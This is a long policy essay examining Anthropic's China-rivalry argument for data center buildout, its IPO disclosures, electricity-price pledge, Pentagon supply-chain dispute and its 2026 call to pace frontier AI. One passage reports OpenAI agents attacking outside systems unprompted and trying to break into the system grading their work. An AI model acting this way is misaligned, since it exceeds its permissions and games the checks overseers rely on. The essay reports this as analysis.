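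Anthropic owns very little of the infrastructure it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Under a newer program, Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and electricity and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing inside. The partners would therefore usually apply for the permits and be the first to benefit from faster permitting.

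Lenders and suppliers carry part of the financial risk. Epoch AI counted about $15.2 billion of loans for 1.43 gigawatts of data centers, and Google promised support under certain conditions if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. These private arrangements weaken the case for using taxpayers' money to support the same construction, at least for a company that Google is willing to back.

### China as a risk to the business

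The prospectus mentions China mainly as a source of risk, in passages that *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) reviews. The company reported that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in September 2025 to attack about 30 organizations, a few of them successfully. It described its model weights as a valuable target for foreign spies, and warned that competitors were trying to copy its models by sending them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. It also warned that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years.

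Anthropic told investors that American restrictions on chip sales had already affected how the world's chip supply was divided, and that further changes could affect what it pays for computing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer's access to them until the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic admitted that it had sometimes broken export rules, and had reported this voluntarily. It therefore supports controls that also burden its own business, which is a point in its favor, even if it gains when Chinese competitors cannot buy chips.

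Anthropic also warned investors that stricter AI regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. The warning is awkward for Anthropic because Ted Cruz and David Sacks had used nearly the same argument against state AI laws and a federal regulator, and opponents of the next safety bill can now quote the prospectus. It doesn't show that Anthropic secretly opposes regulation, since companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic also warned that its safety views might provoke "political backlash," as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

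Anthropic completed the offering on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic justified its spending on computing by its growth and its competition with other labs. In the parts that Forlini, Zhou and Mowshowitz describe, it did not base any of its commitments on the lead that the United States needs over China. This is fairly strong evidence that commercial demand determined the size of the commitments, and that Anthropic presented them as a national need only to some audiences.

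### Chinese customers and Gulf money

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of whether it believes the China argument than its statements to investors, which are inconclusive. This is especially true where acting on the argument cost the company money.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by businesses based in China or in other countries where it does not offer Claude, even if those companies operated elsewhere. Before that, a Chinese firm could get around the ban on use in China through a foreign subsidiary, such as one in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been between 4 and 5 percent of its annualized revenue in July 2025.

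Anthropic had some selfish reasons for the ban, which made it harder for Chinese labs to copy Claude by questioning it. A company short of computing capacity can also sell what it frees up to other customers. But no law forced Anthropic to turn those customers away, and few companies give up sales they could have kept. The ban is therefore good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China, though it doesn't show how many data centers the United States needs.

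Anthropic's decision to seek investment from the Gulf is evidence to the contrary. In July 2025, the month Anthropic released its report on building in America, WIRED published a message in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on." He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round, in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead another in February 2026.

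Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving that government control over AI. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, in line with Anthropic's warning to the White House that March. The founders' special class of stock also carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so a foreign fund cannot take over the company by buying ordinary shares.

Investors without votes can still influence a company. A company that hopes to raise another few billion dollars from a government next year may be reluctant to criticize it this year, and Amodei saw this danger. The profits also go to states that he would not trust with the technology.

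The two decisions suggest that Anthropic will follow the democratic argument when doing so costs a few percent of revenue, but not when it thinks its place at the frontier is at stake. It reasoned similarly when it later dropped its general promise to pause. A company that reasons this way can justify almost anything that keeps it competitive, so the democratic argument is a poor guide to which money Anthropic would refuse.

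Anthropic has also looked outside the United States for computing. The Better Data Center Project found that Anthropic's only disclosed commitments to renewable power were in Norway and Canada, both connected with data centers there. Both countries are democracies and American allies, so these deals fit the policy Amodei described in 2025, but they fit less well with the claim that building abroad is dangerous. If Norway is a safe place for Anthropic's computing, some of the 50 gigawatts could go to allied countries with spare electricity, and the United States would have less need to speed up its own permitting.

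### A promise to cover higher electricity bills

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. Its *Covering electricity price increases* repeated the figure of 50 gigawatts but replaced the 2028 deadline with "over the next several years." The company wrote that the United States had to build quickly to stay competitive in AI and protect national security, but that AI companies should not leave American households "to pick up the tab."

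A data center can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. The first is the cost of new power lines and substations, which a utility may spread across all its customers. Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need, including the share that consumers would normally pay. It would do this through higher monthly electricity charges, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Anthropic Absorbing Data Centre Power Costs?*

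If a customer pays for an upgrade monthly and leaves early, part of the cost remains unpaid. Suppose an upgrade costs $120 million and Anthropic pays $1 million a month for ten years, ignoring interest. If it left after four years, $72 million would still be unpaid. Households would be protected only if the contract required Anthropic to pay the rest, or if another large customer took its place.

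The second way is through the market. When demand rises faster than supply, the wholesale price goes up for everyone in the region. If a new data center raised that price by $1 per megawatt-hour and other customers used 100 million megawatt-hours a year, they would pay $100 million more a year without using any more electricity. Anthropic promised to bring new generation online to match its demand. Where this was not yet running, it promised to work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect on prices (quoted by Willison in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*).

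That estimate would be hard to make. Willison cites a Bloomberg finding that wholesale electricity near data centers costs as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier, but fuel prices, weather and retiring power plants also affect prices. The estimate depends on what the price would have been without Anthropic, and it could vary by tens of millions of dollars depending on the assumptions. Briefly's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* included criticism that the plan lacked detail. When Anthropic made the promise, it gave no information about agreements with energy companies to fulfill it, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity infrastructure costs to protect consumers*.

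The largest gap in Anthropic's promise concerns rented computing. Where Anthropic leases capacity in existing data centers, it promised only to look for further ways to address its effect on electricity prices, and it has since become clear how much capacity it rents. The promise seems to cover the Texas and New York sites that Fluidstack is building for Anthropic. It is much less clear that the promise protects households near SpaceX's or Microsoft's data centers.

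The promise still went further than Anthropic's proposals of July 2025. It included commitments to help local communities and to use systems that cut electricity consumption when the grid is under strain. But it is voluntary and does not bind other companies. If they use most of the 50 gigawatts, they will cause most of the effect on electricity bills.

The promise doesn't cover pollution either. The Better Data Center Project estimates that gas will supply about 87 percent of the power for Anthropic's contracted American sites in 2028 and coal 11 percent. It puts the resulting carbon dioxide emissions at 17 to 38 million tons a year, with a middle estimate of 32 million, slightly more than California's power plants emitted in 2024. The group assumes that any new demand without its own renewable supply makes gas and coal plants run more. This is reasonable for the next few years, but emissions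 would fall if Anthropic bought clean power in the United States.

So far Anthropic has bought gas equipment. In November 2026 it took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a company in San Antonio, for $3.4 billion (Stan 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls it the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company. Generators on site put less pressure on the grid and on local electricity prices, but they release their exhaust in the neighborhood. They also let a company avoid the connection queues that Anthropic had cited as a reason for federal intervention. A company has a weaker case for making a utility connect it first if it can buy its own power supply for about $2 billion a gigawatt.

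### Local opposition

By late 2026, the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had each called for a moratorium on new data centers, according to *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* (Scott, 2026). Texas is one of the two states Anthropic named for its $50 billion investment. The project offers little to the people who will live near it, since its 800 permanent jobs are spread over at least two states and amount to one for every $62.5 million spent.

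Anthropic has responded to such opposition mainly with money. Its February promise cited national security as a reason for the country to build quickly, but did not tell households to accept higher bills to beat China. President Trump wanted a federal law that would override state AI rules, but even that law would leave most state powers over data centers in place.

The China argument would do little to persuade local opponents of a data center. It might convince a governor that the United States needs more data centers, but not that one should be in her own state, since a site in Kentucky or West Virginia would help the United States stay ahead of China just as much. To persuade her, a company has to talk about jobs, taxes, electricity bills, water and noise, as the developer of any other large building would.

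## December 2025 to June 2026: a harder line on China and a clash with the Pentagon

Anthropic was signing contracts for gigawatts of computing by the end of 2025, but its officials in Washington talked mainly about chips when they discussed China. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, testified to a Senate foreign relations subcommittee on December 2. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI. He also told the senators that AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first.

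Chhabra named energy as China's first advantage. He repeated Anthropic's comparison of new power plants and added one about reserve margin, the amount by which a grid's generating capacity exceeds peak demand. He put China's at 80 to 100 percent and a typical American regional grid's at 15 percent, so China can treat data centers as a convenient use for surplus electricity. But none of his four recommendations dealt with electricity, perhaps because the committee handles foreign policy and has no say over American permits. He wanted tighter controls on China's access to chips and to the machines that make them, limits on remote access to American chips and models, and voluntary standards that would lead allies to prefer American AI.

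Chhabra probably overstated the gap in chip production when he told the senators that American-designed chips outnumbered Chinese ones by something like a hundred to one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia is making about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, with 26 times the computing power. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Chhabra was describing an earlier year and every American designer, but his looks high.

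Chhabra urged the administration not to sell China the H200, and compared relaxing the controls to the decision to let China into the World Trade Organization. Later that month the administration agreed to the sales. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Unlike warheads, most AI chips run ordinary commercial software, so the comparison depends on his forecast that a data center full of them will soon run AI that decides wars. The comparison can also be used against Anthropic, since no government would let a private company own nuclear weapons and set the terms for their use.

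That month Amodei also published "The Adolescence of Technology," an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. In 2024 he had written mostly about how democracies could get ahead of their rivals, but the new essay also discussed what they must not do with their lead. Passages quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) call for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies. He thought democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like the autocracies they opposed.

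### Two futures for 2028

The most detailed version of the China argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May 14 policy paper that describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. The United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and made American models harder to copy. When an American lab makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

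In the bad future, Washington has loosened the controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its models faster than America deploys its own, both in its economy and in its armed forces. Chinese military hackers break into more American infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba build many cheap data centers in poorer countries.

The paper's bad scenario for 2028 is much like the present. Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American models were "at least several months" ahead of China's in May 2026. The main change by 2028 would be in what the models can do. Anthropic's example was Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. A country with a few months' head start on a system like that could do a great deal of damage. The introduction also warns that China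 could overtake America, but this doesn't happen in the scenario.

Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead described an ongoing contest over the best models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability. But it also wanted to "lock in" a lead, and argued that an advantage in computing compounds because AI increasingly helps build better AI. A lead that compounds is not very different from a finish line. It also gives the country behind a reason to act early, as Katzke and Futerman had argued in 2024. Anthropic expected an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but did not consider what China might do while it could still prevent that advantage.

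### Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible

Anthropic's figures on chip production match independent estimates. The company cited an analysis in which Huawei's output, measured by computing power, falls to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027. It also answered the objection that export controls push China to make its own chips, pointing out that Beijing's big semiconductor programs began years before the controls.

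According to Anthropic, Chinese labs stay close to American labs in two ways, one of which is getting American chips despite export controls. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

The other is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which passes on some of its skill without the cost of the research. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objected to Chinese labs using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, and quoted a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that saves labs from building their own training data. This is decent evidence that the copying happens and helps, but Anthropic did not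 estimate how many months it saves.

Nor did it explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. A rough check is possible. If computing power grows at the same rate in both countries, the one behind reaches the leader's current level after

years behind = log(ratio of computing power) / log(yearly growth factor)

If both grow 2.5 times a year, about the recent rate for newly sold chips, a 12-month lead requires a ratio of 2.5 to one and a 24-month lead requires 6.25 to one. The United States already had an advantage of eight or nine to one at the end of 2025, even after counting a middle estimate of smuggled chips on China's side. Parrack's ratio for individual labs, 3.5 to one, would put a leading Chinese lab about 16 months behind its American counterpart.

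If computing power decided everything, America would already have the lead that Anthropic hopes for, so something else must be helping Chinese labs. Smuggling can't be the whole answer, because America's computing advantage of eight or nine to one already accounts for smuggled chips. Even if renting chips abroad cut that ratio to five to one, computing power alone would still predict a lag of 21 months. Distillation probably explains part of the difference. The rest may come from published research, good engineers, and the ease of building something once another lab has shown that it works. Export controls and a ban on distillation would do little about these other factors, so a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible only if copying accounts for much of China's progress.

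### Whether the lead would make AI safer

Anthropic argued that close competition with China would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. This repeated Amodei's 2025 argument about using a lead to buy time and added new evidence on Chinese labs. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

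These are good reasons to worry about a Chinese lead, at least while Chinese labs take so few precautions. They don't show that American labs would be more careful if they were further ahead. In Anthropic's good future, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which means that nobody has used much of it to take more care. That future has several leading labs, all American, so by Anthropic's own reasoning they would still feel pressure to hurry. Anthropic's revised scaling policy already tied some of its precautions to what such competitors did.

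In 2025, Ted Cruz had already argued against state AI laws by appealing to the fear of falling behind that Anthropic described, even though America's advantage in chips was large by any measure. One study cited by Anthropic projects that the advantage would grow to eleven to one if the controls get tighter, but that may not reassure a politician who was unmoved by eight to one.

Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expected the talks to go best if the United States had a large lead. A stronger country might get better terms, but Beijing could also decide it has little to gain from talking to a government whose policy is to keep China a year or two behind.

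### What Anthropic asked for in May

Anthropic asked the government to close gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking tools and to spend more on enforcing them. It also asked Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and the government to help labs share information about the attackers. Finally, it asked the Trump administration to keep promoting exports of American AI. Tighter chip controls would reduce chipmakers' sales, while the other measures would directly help Anthropic, which sells AI models.

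Anthropic's May 2026 paper made no requests about power plants, permits or federal land. It listed "abundant and cheap energy" among China's strengths, but argued that China could not compete without enough chips. In July 2025, Anthropic had warned that the United States could lose its lead because of delays at home. The 2026 paper described in detail how the United States might lose that lead, but did not include slow construction among the causes.

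Anthropic may have left construction to its earlier report, whose proposals it had not withdrawn. But its most careful account of the threat from China gives almost no support to the claim that building data centers faster is a national security imperative. The bad future in that account results from gaps in chip controls and from copied models, and it would happen even if every American data center opened on time.

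### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The administration was treating Anthropic as a security risk while the company was asking it to be tougher on China. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, the month *Build AI in America* came out, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person making the decision.

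In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons. A promise to obey the law would not have removed its concern about surveillance, because it thought existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can legally buy Americans' personal data from data brokers, and AI could analyze that data on an enormous scale.

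On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had suggested using the same act, as a last resort, to make utilities connect AI training sites.

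Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal label followed on March 3, under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. Congress passed the older one out of concern about attacks on military systems, and the department's instructions had described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements."

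### The government's case

The government's argument was partly about who should decide how the military fights. Officers answer to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the laws, and a company that keeps its own list of forbidden uses takes some of that decision for itself. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable," but that the department had other suppliers and none of them would ever have a veto over it.

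The other part was about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a meeting on December 4, two days after Chhabra's testimony, Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its rules if officials called the company in real time. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been a poor one for a commander under attack. Michael also cited an incident after the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his claim that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the department imposed the label, Amodei had told it that he had no objection to how it had used Claude.

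Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. But it trains every new version, and testing can't reveal everything a model might refuse to do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that a military that depends on an AI supplier faces too much uncertainty if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

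These are good reasons for the department to buy AI from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But they do much less to justify forbidding every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the armed forces.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It won the California case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

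Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. The day after the label became formal, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model.

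The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, disagreed and in April refused to suspend the label during what it called "an active military conflict," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing tasks the military considered necessary, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic's motives did not matter under that law. Katsas also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

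Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law, which lists manipulation alongside sabotage, covered only deliberate, deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order and ends Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic outside their defense work. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. In September, the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

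On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

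### What the dispute says about Anthropic's argument

In 2025 Anthropic asked officials to treat American AI leadership as a matter of national security, and to consider emergency powers to protect it. In 2026 officials made a security claim against Anthropic, and an appeals court largely deferred to them. Hegseth would probably have done the same if Anthropic had never mentioned China, and the laws he used were years old. But the episode shows the risk for any company that encourages the government to make exceptions for security, because officials decide what counts as a threat and may decide that the company is one.

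The two courts also disagreed on a question close to one of Floyd's tests for a justified securitization, which is that the speaker must sincerely intend to protect what they say is in danger. Lin looked for that sincerity and did not find it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had a reasonable fear and thought that was enough.

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of its sincerity than anything it has written about China. The company told Lin's court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that talked about national security only to win government business would have signed. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, but Lin answered that her earlier order had paused most of the measures. Amodei also could not have known in February how investors would react.

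The refusal also exposes a gap in the case for a democratic lead. In May, Anthropic wrote that responsibility for shaping AI's rules "should rest with democratically elected governments," and Hegseth could have said the same. Anthropic can reply that democracy means courts and legislatures as well as a defense secretary, and that Congress has not caught up with what AI makes possible. But until Congress does, somebody has to decide, and in this case a private company did. If a democratic government might use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens, then a democratic lead in AI is not enough. There also need to be legal limits on how that government uses AI at home, and the May paper did not propose any.

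### Mandatory testing, and a different view of data centers

In June, Amodei proposed legal limits on the government's use of AI in "Policy on the AI Exponential." Courts or a legal review panel might have the power to switch off autonomous weapons. Congress would ban the use of these weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis. These rules would write into law much of what Anthropic had demanded by contract, and they would bind every supplier. That would meet the government's objection that a company should not set the limits. Amodei wrote that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to governments or companies.

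Amodei's main proposal was mandatory testing. Independent evaluators would check every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents. Nine months earlier Amodei had wanted only loose requirements, but he now wrote that the dangers had become clear enough for binding rules, and gave Mythos as the main example.

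Amodei wanted the blocking power limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favoritism. After February the reason was easy to see, since a government that had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor could also find a reason to block its next model. Opponents of AI regulation have similar worries about regulators in general, and his safeguards might persuade a few of them.

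The essay was no softer on China. Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines, and wanted democracies to share chips with each other but not with adversaries. He saw no contradiction between this position and compulsory testing, and suggested that allies adopt compatible tests so that companies would not face different ones in every country. But he did not say how long the tests would take or how much they might shorten the American lead, which an opponent worried about China would ask first.

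Amodei mentioned data centers only in the part of the essay about jobs and taxes. He repeated that AI companies should pay for the electricity price increases they cause. He saw public hostility to data centers as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI," and thought the answer was to deal with those anxieties directly. He did not ask for faster permits, federal land or 50 gigawatts. His closest request was that the democratic coalition have enough classified computing for its defense, an amount that would depend on military needs rather than commercial demand.

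He may be right about some of the opposition. A person who fears losing a job to AI has no vote on whether a model gets built, but can speak against a data center at a county meeting. Other complaints are about the data centers themselves, such as a higher electricity bill or a row of gas generators near a school. If the hostility does come from a wider fear about AI, exempting data centers from local review, as Anthropic's 2025 proposals for federal land would have done, would take away one of the few places where people can express that fear.

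## September to December 2026: the call to slow down and the answer that China would win

In 2025 Amodei asked the government to help the AI industry build faster. On September 12, 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026).

Pressure to slow down had been growing inside the labs. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several other Anthropic leaders had already signed a petition by lab employees who wanted the industry to be able to slow down deliberately. Days before the essay, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon quit and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI had also just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for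 a slowdown in new developments*.

### Two reasons and three steps

Amodei's first reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that it had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's second reason was a security incident at OpenAI. A group of its AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, attacked external computer systems without being asked to. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. They did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. The incidents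 are good evidence that the problem is real, but the estimate of 6 to 12 months is his own extrapolation.

He did not think a slowdown would have made sense in 2023, when others proposed one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

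Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree on.
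3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In October Anthropic gave this kind of inside access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* that it can require narrow cuts to their reports but can't veto them. METR can therefore embarrass Anthropic, which gives it some influence over a company that sells itself on safety, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

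### What pacing would limit

Pacing would limit how quickly models become more capable, but Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." None of his three steps, as he states them, limits how many chips a company may buy or how many data centers it may fill with them.

Anthropic kept adding computing capacity and power after the essay. This is consistent with the essay, because a company can use new chips to serve customers or do safety research.

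Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, defines pacing more precisely. A lab would research new models below full speed, for example by capping the compute it spends on that research, and would continue to deploy its existing models. A lab with 10 units of compute might use 6 for research and 4 for customers. If the lab capped research at 4 units, it would have 6 for customers. It would still need as many data centers, and in a compute shortage it would probably earn more money for a while.

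But such a cap would weaken the security case for building. That case rests mainly on the need for huge training sites, which would be less urgent if the industry slowed down.

### A slowdown no longer than the American lead

The essay also set a limit on how much American companies should slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes that limit as the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that this would pose "grave danger." He thought Chinese developers might lose control of their AI, and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

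He made the same argument to ChinaTalk in 2025, that a lead gives the leader time for safety. The lead had been a reason to hope that America could be cautious, and now it also limited how much caution he would accept without an agreement with China.

Amodei therefore wanted to lengthen America's lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. He also wanted action against distillation. According to a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years."

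These measures all hold China back without depending on faster building in the United States. That fits his 2025 warning about relying on acceleration.

But the timing is a problem for his plan. In May Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months." Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work, and he feared a disaster within 6 to 12 months. If the lead is eight months, American companies can slow down by eight months at most, and the measures that would give them more time will take years to take full effect. Amodei could answer that eight months is much better than nothing and that chip controls start to work at once. But by his own numbers, the safety work he wants probably requires either an agreement with China or a longer lead than the United States has.

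### Trump's answer

Two of Amodei's main competitors supported him within hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Grech (2026) notes in *Dario Is Right* that neither man had publicly defended the idea again by September 17, after President Trump attacked it.

Trump told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). In a series of Truth Social posts on September 14, he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). He presented the push for a slowdown as benefiting China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).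 European governments, which might have been partners in Amodei's second step, said that halting AI was not an option.

Trump also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Chitwood 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). He called the risk a hoax and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

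This is the clearest case so far of the China argument working against safety. The president rejected a slowdown that the heads of three leading AI companies wanted, and he gave China as a reason. Amodei had been telling Washington since 2023 that the rivalry with China was important, so he could only reply that the lead was long enough to give up some of it. That is harder to explain in a sentence than "whoever wins, wins."

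But Trump also said the danger was a hoax, a reason unrelated to China, so he might have rejected the proposal even if America had no rival. He refused to support a new effort rather than striking down an existing safety rule, and companies could have begun most of that effort without him.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made a fuller case on Trump's side. He sees two ways to win the AI race, reaching superintelligence first or publishing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan assumes that somebody can inspect a model before release and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. China already leads in open models, and Qwen, one Chinese model family, had three billion downloads in six months.

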